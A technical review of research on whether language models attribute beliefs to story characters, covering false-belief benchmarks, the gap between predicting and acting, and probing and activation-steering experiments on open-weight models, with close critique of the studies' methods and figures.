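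Models can attribute a mistaken belief to a character who has seen everything. Natalie Shapira and colleagues compared two stories, which *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reproduces. In both, a character named Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie is out of the room when Michal moves the ring in the first story, but she never leaves in the second. ChatGPT got the first right and the second wrong. Shapira and colleagues concluded that models rely on shallow heuristics in such tests.

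The wording of the question may encourage this error. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages about a character whose object gets moved. They compared the probabilities each model gave the old and new locations after endings such as "John thinks the book is in the" and "John looks for the book in the". Only 14 models' probabilities depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Both models and people favoured the old location more after "thinks" than after "looks". One plausible reason is that people often say "John thinks it's in the box" when they know or suspect that it isn't.

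Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that verbs like "thinks" also increase false-belief answers in the true-belief condition, where those answers are wrong. They then asked OLMo 2 13B, an open-weight model, about the other character, who always knows where the object is. Its answers still shifted with the verb and with what the first character knew. Ullman had seen a similar mistake in GPT-3.5, which gave a 99% probability to a character named Mark thinking that a cat was in a basket after Mark himself had moved it from the basket to a box.

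This complicates the comparison between belief and action questions, because belief questions contain words like "believes" and action questions usually don't. A rough calculation with text-davinci-003's BigToM scores shows how much of the gap this could explain. It assumes that the wording only changes how strong the evidence of a false belief must be before the model gives that answer, and that the strength of this evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the true-belief and false-belief conditions. A change in that threshold that raised true-belief accuracy from 82% to 96% would then lower false-belief accuracy from 82% to about 53%, but it actually fell to 27%. On these assumptions, the change in threshold explains only about half the drop, and the model's predictions of actions did depend less on what the character saw than its answers about beliefs did.

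SimpleToM asks whether Mary is "aware" of the mould, so the result for "thinks" may not apply exactly. But asking whether someone is aware of a hidden problem might also hint that they aren't.

### Predicting another player and responding to one

In these tests the model only answers questions about other people. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should also test whether a model can act on its predictions. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt rationally to others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the knowing-doing gap.

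Their main experiment used 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how far the model fell short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points the model won) ÷ number of rounds

Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply is paper. A player who always chose paper would have a regret of 0, and one who chose at random would have a regret of about 1.

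Llama-2-70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves when asked, but its regret was 0.97, no better than random play. Playing the best reply to each of its own predictions would have cut its regret to 0.05. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, predicted 96.7% of the moves and had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

If a player has always played rock, a language model can predict rock again by continuing the pattern in the record of the game. This hardly requires attributing a belief to anyone. Riemer and colleagues define both abilities by behaviour, without requiring the model to represent mental states. Their result is therefore evidence that models fail to use their predictions, but only indirect evidence about beliefs.

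Some of the regret has causes other than ignored predictions. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3-70B which move the opponent was about to make, the model still often failed to choose the winning reply, and its regret was 0.24. Its regret was lower, at 0.12, when the prompt instead contained three examples of good reasoning. They suspect that the long record of past rounds causes much of the difficulty.

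A smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, but when asked, it correctly predicted 63.7% of the opponent's moves. Following those predictions would have raised its regret to 0.54, so a model's answers can also understate the ability it shows in its actions. However, the model did badly against an opponent who reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.91.

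### Newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model that Gu and colleagues tested. It predicted behaviour exactly as well as Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year and a half earlier, but was much better at judging whether behaviour was reasonable. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a chain of thought before answering, even without being told to. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, also reasoning models, did best on the behaviour and judgment questions. But o1, the full version of o1-preview, predicted only 58.8% of behaviours correctly, and 60.2% when set to reason more.

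*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models without built-in reasoning. On one test, both did much better without the multiple-choice options, so their scores with the options had understated their ability.

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published SimpleToM scores for models released that year. Papers from 2026 report scores for older models. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), for instance, Llama-3-70B answered 97% of belief questions and 76% of action questions correctly.

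*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same model, so the size of the gap is uncertain even for a single model. The results may differ because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Gu and colleagues had the model write an answer.

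Saxena and colleagues asked whether models lack the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. They also trained a small set of added parameters on one answered question from the same family of scenarios. Accuracy was only 37.1% with this training alone and 69.7% with both the training and the reminder.

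Putting the answered question in the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example evidently didn't teach Llama to take ignorance into account in general. Saxena and colleagues point out that such gains don't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The reminder is the best evidence that Llama had much of that knowledge, since it almost always gives the information in the reminder correctly when asked.

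In the most demanding recent test, models have to create beliefs in characters. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne story. To make Sally wrongly believe that the marble is in the basket, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. The model could move objects and direct characters between rooms, but couldn't persuade anyone by talking. Some tasks required a belief about another character's belief, and some had up to three goals. The 600 tasks came from placing 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel.

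For each task, they also wrote a story in which the goals were already met and asked the model about the characters' beliefs and the real situation. A model passed this question version only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each version, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Model | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
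|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Forty people each did 15 tasks in the acting version. On the false-belief tasks, they scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lower than GPT-5, but only the difference from GPT-5 was statistically significant. All of them had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so GPT-5 outperformed a group already screened for basic ability. However, GPT-5's success varied more across settings than the participants' did.

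Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering questions than at acting. This looks like the gap in SimpleToM, but acting is also harder because the model has to plan several steps and meet all the goals at once, whereas it can answer the questions one at a time.

GPT-5 had no such gap, and its answers predicted its actions poorly. It achieved the goals in 82% of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it failed. A researcher who used only the questions would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 could not do 74 of the tasks.

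GPT-5 plants false beliefs in 80% of these tasks but predicts what people like Mary will do only 64% of the time. One possible reason is that Slater and colleagues told the model which beliefs to produce, while SimpleToM doesn't tell it that Mary's knowledge matters. If so, prompting GPT-5 to consider who is aware of what should close most of its gap on SimpleToM, as it did for GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues didn't try that prompt on reasoning models.

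## Reading and shifting beliefs in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, then altered those activations to see whether the model's answers would change. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an open-weight model of similar size.

### Reading beliefs from single attention heads

They gave the model a BigToM story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and no question. At the last token, they recorded the output of every attention head. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each story produced 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true (the oracle label) and another to predict whether the protagonist would call it true (the protagonist label). They later tested the model's answers on different stories.

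Many heads encoded the oracle label, in all but the earliest layers. The best head averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data and was equally accurate in both conditions. For the protagonist label, most heads were no more accurate than chance, but Zhu and colleagues report validation accuracies of over 80% for a group in the middle layers. The best head for this label averaged 78.3% over the 100 splits, and the ten best were all in layer 10.

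These figures are close to 75%, which a linear probe can reach even if a head encodes what Noor saw and what is true without combining them. Zhu and colleagues found that their ten best heads all beat 75% by a statistically significant margin, but only by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and every split reused the same stories. This is weak evidence that any single head has combined the two facts into Noor's belief.

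They also trained a four-way probe on each head to predict both labels at once. Guessing would give 25%, and the best head reached 79.0%. But a four-way probe can do the combining itself, so this isn't the stronger evidence it appears to be. The probe computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose a head encodes *s*, which is +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it, and *r*, which is +1 if the statement is really true and −1 if it is false. The last column shows the scores when Noor missed the swap and the statement names oat milk, so that *s* and *r* are both −1.

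| Class | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She believes it, and it is true | *s* + *r* | −2 |
| She doesn't believe it, and it is false | *s* − *r* | 0 |
| She doesn't believe it, but it is true | −*s* + *r* | 0 |
| She believes it, but it is false | −*s* − *r* | 2 |

The last class wins, which is correct, although the head contained only the two facts from which Noor's belief follows.

*Agentic Large Language Models* interprets the probe results as evidence that the model represents the character's perspective separately from the reader's. The results do show that the model's activations clearly encode what is true in the story. For Noor's belief, it is safer to conclude that some attention heads contain enough information to infer it.

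### The intervention formula

To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues borrowed a method from research on truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used it to raise the share of truthful answers that Alpaca, another open-weight model, gave on a test of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method changes what a layer's attention heads add to the residual stream:

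**x**ₗ₊₁ = **x**ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₗₕ [ Attₗₕ(*P*ₗₕ **x**ₗ) + α σₗₕ **θ**ₗₕ ]

- **x**ₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, and **x**ₗ₊₁ is the stream after the heads have added to it. The formula leaves out the feed-forward part.
- *P*ₗₕ converts the stream into the smaller space in which head *h* works, and *Q*ₗₕ converts the head's output back.
- Att is the head's attention operation.
- **θ**ₗₕ is the direction of the push. It is zero for every head that the researchers leave alone.
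- σₗₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so heads that normally vary more get a larger push.
- α is the strength of the push, measured in standard deviations.

Without the term α σₗₕ **θ**ₗₕ, the formula describes what the heads normally do. Zhu and colleagues applied the push to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, for every token the model wrote. They chose the number of heads and the strength of the push by trying many combinations.

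In this invented example, one head's output has two numbers instead of 128, and **θ** = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 0.5 and α = 4. The push is 4 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The "reading" in the table is how far the output lies along **θ**. For an output of (1.5, 0.5), it is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3.

| Version | Output | Reading | Output after the push | Reading after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
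| Noor misses the swap | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.3 | (2.7, 2.1) | 3.3 |
| Noor sees the swap | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 |

If the later layers produce "oat milk" only when the reading is above 2, the model answers "almond milk" in both versions before the push. After the push, it answers "oat milk" only when Noor missed the swap, which is correct. The push is the same in both versions, so the readings stay 1.8 apart and the difference between the answers comes from the head, not the push. With α = 8, the readings would be 5.3 and 3.5, and the model would answer "oat milk" even when Noor had watched the swap.

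### Which directions changed the answers

Zhu and colleagues tried four kinds of direction, one of which was random. The protagonist direction raises the probe's probability that the character believes the statement, and the minus-oracle direction lowers the probability that the statement is true. The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and raises the probability that the statement is false but the character believes it.

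The table shows percentage accuracy on forward-belief questions in the true-belief and false-belief conditions. The discrimination scores in brackets, here and below, are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Direction | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 (0.28) | 73 / 47 (0.20) |
| Random | 97 / 33 (0.30) | 72 / 49 (0.21) |
| Protagonist | 96 / 30 (0.26) | 73 / 50 (0.23) |
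| Minus oracle | 84 / 49 (0.33) | 65 / 46 (0.11) |
| Joint | 85 / 66 (0.51) | 63 / 74 (0.37) |

Pushing the same heads in a random direction instead of the joint direction had almost no effect, so disturbing those heads isn't enough to change the answers. The minus-oracle direction, a stricter comparison, raised Mistral's discrimination score by only 0.05, while the joint direction raised it by 0.23.

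Surprisingly, the protagonist direction had no effect, even though it seems to be the one that represents the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal about reality masks it. Another possible reason is that this direction doesn't favour either answer. It represents "she believes this statement", which could support "oat milk" and "almond milk" equally while the model is choosing between them. Only "oat milk" fits the minus-oracle direction, which represents "this statement is false", and the joint direction, which represents "she believes this, and it is false".

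If this is right, both directions that affected Mistral's answers push them towards the pitcher's original contents whether or not Noor saw the swap. Such a push can still raise the discrimination score if the model already distinguishes the two versions, as the worked example shows.

### Scores on all three kinds of question

For each kind of question, Zhu and colleagues trained new probes and derived a new joint direction. The last column gives the percentage of stories the model got right in both versions.

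| Model and question | Before steering | After steering | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward belief | 95 / 33 (0.28) | 85 / 66 (0.51) | 31 → 58 |
| Mistral, forward action | 92 / 30 (0.22) | 88 / 41 (0.29) | 26 → 31 |
| Mistral, backward belief | 91 / 22 (0.13) | 61 / 44 (0.05) | 16 → 41 |
| DeepSeek, forward belief | 73 / 47 (0.20) | 63 / 74 (0.37) | 37 → 38 |
| DeepSeek, forward action | 77 / 48 (0.25) | 75 / 60 (0.35) | 31 → 39 |
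| DeepSeek, backward belief | 64 / 50 (0.14) | 54 / 66 (0.20) | 29 → 31 |

False-belief accuracy rose and true-belief accuracy fell in every row, which is what a general push towards "the character is mistaken" would do. Even so, the discrimination score rose in five of the six rows.

With steering, Mistral got both versions of the backward-belief stories right far more often, but its discrimination score fell because the share of stories it got wrong in both versions rose from 3% to 36%. A model that always picks one of the two options can only get both versions wrong by treating the mistaken character as knowing the truth and the knowledgeable character as mistaken. It would be strange for steering to cause that in a third of the stories.

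Invalid answers are a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as invalid if it wasn't in the required format, and strong steering made such answers more common. If all of the 36% were invalid, Mistral would have scored 95% and 69% on the remaining stories, for a discrimination score of 0.64. If none were, steering made the model slightly worse at distinguishing the two versions. The paper plots the share of invalid answers for forward-belief questions but not for backward-belief ones, so this row doesn't show whether steering helped.

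DeepSeek's forward-belief result is puzzling in the opposite way. Its discrimination score rose by 0.17, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose by only one percentage point. Almost all of the score's rise came from a drop in the share it got wrong in both versions, from 17% to 1%.

### Ability or answering bias

The paper's appendix prints every forward-belief answer that steering changed from wrong to right or right to wrong, so readers can check what the scores mean. Each condition had 100 stories.

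Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's answers in the false-belief condition and made no correct answers wrong. But in 13 of those 33, including the one about Juan's tomatoes, the original answer already included the right belief in words, and only the letter was wrong.

In the true-belief condition, steering made ten correct answers score as wrong and corrected none. Three of the ten still gave the right letter, but in a format that the scoring program didn't accept. In the other seven, Mistral attributed an outdated belief to a character who had noticed the change. One of these seven involved Ravi, a farmer whose mangoes a monkey eats. Steering corrected Mistral's answer for the version in which Ravi misses the theft. But in the version in which he watches it happen, which Mistral had answered correctly without steering, the steered model also answered that he believes the branch has ripe mangoes.

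The steered answers often included phrases such as "initially" or "before the power outage". The joint direction may therefore partly represent the earlier situation in the story rather than what the character believes.

A rough calculation like the one for text-davinci-003 suggests that a changed threshold for attributing a false belief could explain about three quarters of the gain in false-belief accuracy. A shift that lowered true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85% would raise false-belief accuracy from 33% to about 57%, whereas it actually rose to 66%.

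If the 13 answers with the right words and the three with the right letter are counted as correct, Mistral goes from 95% and 46% before steering to 88% and 66% after it. The same calculation now predicts 64% in the false-belief condition, very close to the actual 66%. This correction is incomplete because the appendix omits answers whose mark stayed the same, and some of those may contain similar mismatches.

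On this reading, Mistral's answers before steering already depended on what the character saw, but a bias towards the real state of the world usually outweighed this. Steering weakened that bias without making the model better at telling the two versions apart. It would therefore have brought out a modest ability the model already had, rather than adding a new one.

DeepSeek's changed answers suggest that steering simply pushed the model towards the letter a, whatever that option said. Steering changed whether the answer was correct in 59 cases, and in 56 of these the model moved from option b to option a. The move fixed or broke the answer depending on which option was correct. A bias towards a can raise the score if the model previously chose b too often, without changing how it handles beliefs. DeepSeek's higher discrimination score is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind.

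*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), a later steering experiment on BigToM, scores answers more safely. It puts the options in random order and takes the letter to which the model assigns the higher probability as its answer. No answer can be invalid, and a preference for one letter should roughly cancel out over many questions. However, a model that identifies the belief but picks the wrong letter, as Mistral did for Juan, would still be marked wrong.

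### Using one direction for other questions

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the joint direction found with forward-belief questions transfers to the other two kinds of question. They tested random directions again.

| Model and question | No steering | Random | Forward-belief direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward action | 92 / 30 (0.22) | 93 / 31 (0.24) | 90 / 40 (0.30) |
| Mistral, backward belief | 91 / 22 (0.13) | 90 / 22 (0.12) | 73 / 38 (0.11) |
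| DeepSeek, forward action | 77 / 48 (0.25) | 76 / 42 (0.18) | 75 / 57 (0.32) |
| DeepSeek, backward belief | 64 / 50 (0.14) | 65 / 47 (0.12) | 57 / 57 (0.14) |

On action questions, the borrowed direction worked about as well as one built for those questions, which scored 0.29 for Mistral and 0.35 for DeepSeek. The heads with the best probes for one kind of question also tended to be the best for the others, and their directions were similar. These results are the paper's best evidence that the models draw on something shared when answering belief and action questions.

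The gains are small, though. The borrowed direction raised DeepSeek's score on actions by 0.07, and a random direction lowered it by the same amount. On backward-belief questions, the borrowed direction didn't raise either model's discrimination score. False-belief accuracy rose, but true-belief accuracy fell by at least as much. Mistral got both versions right for 22% of stories instead of 16%, but it also got both wrong more often, so invalid answers may again have affected the result. All the questions offer options a and b, so a preference for one letter would carry over along with anything about belief.

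Two further tests make a preference for one letter a less likely explanation in Mistral's case. Zhu and colleagues applied the same direction to ToMi, a set of stories in a very different style. In a typical story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction left it at 63.3%. Accuracy over all the questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%, so accuracy on the other questions must have risen less or fallen.

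They also tested the steered model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. It scored 57.7% with steering and 57.5% without. A strong push towards one letter would probably have lowered the score. They didn't report this test for DeepSeek, the model whose answers most suggested a preference for one letter.

Zhu and colleagues also traced which words in a story most affect the reading along the joint direction. They described what the character wanted and did, the event that changed the object, and whether the character noticed it. A representation of belief should depend on exactly these words, but a head that only detected phrases like "does not see" would also respond to some of them.

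### Beliefs in grid-world videos

Phrases like these are less of a problem when a model has to work out from a video what a character can see. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with models that process video as well as text. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. Each shows a small map from above, with three rooms and two characters drawn as coloured triangles.

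In one story, the yellow character watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white character then moves to the purple room. If the yellow character left its door open, it sees the move and should believe the white character is in the purple room. If it closed the door, it should still believe the white character is in the red room. The true-belief and false-belief conditions differ only in whether the door is open. But the written description states whether the yellow character can see outside, so the model lacks this cue only when it gets the video alone.

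With video and text together, GPT-4o answered all questions correctly when the door was closed but only 6.2% when it was open, giving it a discrimination score of 0.06. It treated the yellow character as mistaken almost regardless of what the character saw, which is the opposite of Mistral's error on BigToM. Li, Liu and colleagues think that models have learned the pattern of false-belief tests too well.

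Li, Liu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two open-weight models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the heads that best predicted the protagonist label, such as head 15 in layer 28, were in the middle to last layers. In Mistral, the best heads for that label were all in layer 10. The researchers suggest that the grid world's simplicity lets information about beliefs travel further through the layers.

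Another possible explanation is how they trained the probes. In the false-belief condition, their positive examples showed the video from the yellow character's perspective, with everything behind the closed door hidden, while the negative examples showed the full video. A probe could tell these apart by detecting that part of the scene was missing. Zhu and colleagues gave the model the same full story whichever label they wanted to predict, so their probes couldn't rely on such a difference.

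Li, Liu and colleagues then steered the models with the same formula, taking the directions from the weights of the protagonist probes. They call the method training-free because it leaves the models' parameters unchanged, but the directions come from labelled examples. The table gives percentage accuracy with the door open and with it closed, followed by the discrimination score.

| Model and input | Before steering | After steering | Both versions right |
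|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, video and text | 53.2 / 42.8 (−0.04) | 63.8 / 51.6 (0.15) | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| LLaVA, video only | 50.8 / 48.2 (−0.01) | 54.4 / 51.2 (0.06) | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 / 97.0 (0.24) | 60.4 / 97.4 (0.58) | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2 / 48.6 (0.01) | 53.8 / 52.2 (0.06) | 5.2 → 18.6 |

Before steering, LLaVA almost never got both versions right, because it nearly always named the same room whether the door was open or closed. Steering raised the share of pairs it got right from 0.8% to 22.0%, but random guessing would get 25% right. Steering could therefore have produced this rise merely by making the answers erratic. Li, Liu and colleagues report no test with random directions, which would have shown whether this happened. The increase in LLaVA's discrimination score to 0.15 is better evidence, because guessing would leave that score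 at zero.

Qwen2-VL's largest gain can't be correct as printed. A model that is right 60.4% of the time with the door open and 97.4% with it closed must get both versions right for at least 57.8% of the stories, but the paper's table gives 31.2%. The paper lists the open-door gain as 33.8 percentage points, and a plausible explanation is that 33.8% is instead the accuracy after steering. The figures would then fit together exactly, and the discrimination score would have risen from 0.24 to 0.31 rather than to 0.58.

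When the models had only video, with no written cue about what the character could see, both discrimination scores stayed close to zero, so steering helped mainly when a description of the scene was available. Steering towards the reader's all-knowing perspective had a weaker effect than steering towards the protagonist's, which suggests that the direction mattered at least somewhat.

Much of the same team later tested models on real first-person video. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about the goals, beliefs and next actions of the person wearing the camera. The heads most informative for these questions were in the middle layers, as in Mistral. But the activations differed between the three kinds of question, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found similar directions for beliefs and actions in BigToM.

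Liu and colleagues therefore stopped using probe weights as directions and instead trained an additional network for each kind of question to move the activations for wrong answers towards those for right ones. They report substantial gains, but this method gives the model more information from the correct answers than a single fixed direction does, so it is harder to attribute the gains to something the model could already do.

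## Scale, prompt wording and a belief vector in Llama-2 and Pythia

The steering experiments described so far used models with about 7 billion parameters, so they can't show whether larger models represent beliefs better. Bortoletto and colleagues probed 12 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Six belong to Meta's Llama-2 family, which comes in three sizes, each as a base model and a chat model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Meta trained the chat models further, first on example answers and then on people's ratings of their answers. The other six are Pythia models, of which five are base models and one is a chat model trained further on example answers only.

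Like Zhu and colleagues, they used BigToM stories with statements attached. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and trained one probe per layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues probed each attention head separately. A probe could therefore use information that no single head contains.

### Effects of size and further training

Probes for the oracle label were close to 100% accurate in most models, often from the first layers on. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters and six layers, reached 95%. Probes for the protagonist label were much less accurate and improved only in the middle layers. They reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, a model of almost the same size.

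Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this difference to training data, because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. But Llama-2 was also released after BigToM, so its training data may include the BigToM stories, whereas Pythia's published training data do not.

Chat training helped most in smaller models. The paper's text reports gains of up to 29% for Llama-2-7B and 26% for Pythia-6.9B. In a plot comparing each model's best layer, Llama-2 gains 20.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. The 29% figure may be higher because it is a relative gain or comes from a single layer. The Pythia chat model learned only from example answers, so the improvement doesn't seem to require human ratings.

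Probes on Zhu and colleagues' best attention heads barely exceeded 75% accuracy, the most a linear probe can reach when the activations don't combine what Noor saw with what the statement claims. The best probe on Llama-2-70B-chat reached about 90%, which is much stronger evidence that a model combines the two. A comparison with an untrained network of the same size would show how much of this accuracy comes from training, but the paper doesn't include one.

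In the earliest layers, the protagonist probes scored below chance (50%). In the smallest Pythia model, even the best layer was far below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probes learned accidental features of the training examples. When they trained the Llama-2-7B-chat probes for fewer than ten steps instead of 1,000, accuracy rose to chance. They also found that Zhu and colleagues' code had replaced every accuracy below 50% with 50%.

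A probe that learns accidental features should normally score 50% on the test, not less. To score far below that, it must learn something in training that is systematically wrong in the test. This would happen if one version of a story were in the training set and another version were in the test set. Noor would call "the pitcher contains almond milk" true if she saw the swap and false if she missed it. A probe that had memorised the statement with its label from one version would get the other version wrong.

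The oracle label for that statement is "true" in both versions, so a probe that memorised the label would give the right answer. The same flaw could explain why oracle probes did so well in early layers, even in a tiny model. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers split the stories for the probes, so this is only a conjecture. If it is right, the oracle accuracies are too high and the protagonist accuracies too low.

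### What the two controls rule out

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two checks on whether the probes succeeded only because they have thousands of weights. In one, they shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance.

This control was almost certain to give that result, because if the labels are random, nothing in the training stories helps a probe predict the labels of the test stories, however many weights it has. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced such controls in 2019, gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could therefore do well by memorising words, and its accuracy showed how much it could memorise. Shuffling the labels story by story prevents this. It also removes any link between the labels and a cue such as "does not see", so the control can't show whether the probe relied on that cue.

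For the other check, they reduced each activation from thousands of numbers to as few as two. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe that uses only the first 100 components has 100 weights and a constant. These smaller probes generally kept most of the accuracy, so the Llama-2 results don't depend on a probe with thousands of weights. The researchers concluded that the model represents beliefs in a small part of the activation space. However, those few directions could also encode a cue such as "does not see".

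### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt in four ways that leave Noor's belief the same.

| Change | Example | Expected effect | Protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Ten meaningless tokens before the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
| Misleading statement | "The water valve is closed" after the statement about Noor | Lower | Lower in all models |
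| Time | "In the end, Noor believes…" | Higher | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | An added sentence about what Noor believes before the swap | Higher | Higher |

The misleading statement lowered the oracle probes' accuracy only slightly, to around 95%. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that language models represent the facts of a story robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

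The misleading statement makes the probe's task harder, because the probe must classify the earlier sentence about Noor from the last token, which now belongs to a sentence about a water valve. But the oracle probe had the same difficulty, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The two labels may also differ in how easy they are to guess from the statement alone. The true statement always describes the situation after the event, such as crushed tomatoes or a branch with no ripe mangoes. If the oracle probe can often detect this from the wording, changes elsewhere in the prompt would hardly affect it. The protagonist label can't be guessed this way, because it also depends on what the character saw. A probe trained on statements without stories would show how much the wording reveals.

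### Whether the knowledge is there but unexpressed

The effect of the prompt makes it harder to establish that a model represents Noor's belief but doesn't express it. Researchers probe activations from a story followed by a statement, but they collect the model's answers with a prompt that contains instructions, a question and two options. If ten meaningless tokens can weaken the representation, a belief that is readable with the first prompt may be missing with the second. Some wrong answers would then come from failing to work out the belief, not from failing to express it.

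But a probe's accuracy can drop even when the model still encodes the information, which may have moved to a different direction or an earlier token. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained new probes for each wording. If they reused the original ones, the drop might mean only that the direction had shifted.

The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy also varies. Llama-2-13B answered 52% of forward-belief questions correctly in the true-belief condition and 44% in the false-belief condition, far below its probe's accuracy of about 80%. Llama-2-70B answered 90% and 87% correctly, about as accurate as its best probe. Forward-belief questions therefore give no evidence of hidden knowledge in the largest base model.

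### The formula for a belief vector

To steer the models, Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, a method that Nina Rimsky and colleagues had used to control behaviours such as flattery and refusal. It needs no probes. The researchers give the model each training story twice, once with the right completion and once with the wrong one, and subtract the activations:

**v**ₗ = average over training stories of [ **a**ₗ(story, right completion) − **a**ₗ(story, wrong completion) ]

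Here **a**ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*. While the model answers a new question, they add α**v**ₗ to the stream at every position after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this requires 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas inference-time intervention, which Zhu and colleagues used, requires 5,120 probes.

In this invented example, the stream has only two numbers.

| Story | Right completion | Wrong completion | Difference |
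|---|---|---|---|
| Noor misses the swap | Oat milk (1.0, 0.9) | Almond milk (−1.0, 0.3) | (2.0, 0.6) |
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk (−1.0, 0.8) | Oat milk (1.0, 0.4) | (−2.0, 0.4) |

The average difference is (0, 0.5), so with α = 2 the researchers would add (0, 1.0). The first number, which depends on which milk the completion names, cancels out, leaving only the second, which is higher for right completions. If all the training stories were false-belief stories, the vector would be (2.0, 0.6) and would mostly push the model towards "oat milk".

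The table gives the percentage of stories that each Llama-2 model got right in both versions with no steering, with inference-time intervention and with contrastive activation addition. All the belief vectors came from forward-belief stories.

| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 / 57 / 57 | 37 / 37 / 53 | 55 / 57 / 57 |
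| Llama-2-13B | 35 / 35 / 66 | 37 / 46 / 55 | 33 / 42 / 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 / 59 / 91 | 38 / 47 / 54 | 31 / 48 / 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 / 78 / 95 | 48 / 50 / 73 | 32 / 37 / 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 / 59 / 89 | 52 / 52 / 60 | 52 / 54 / 80 |

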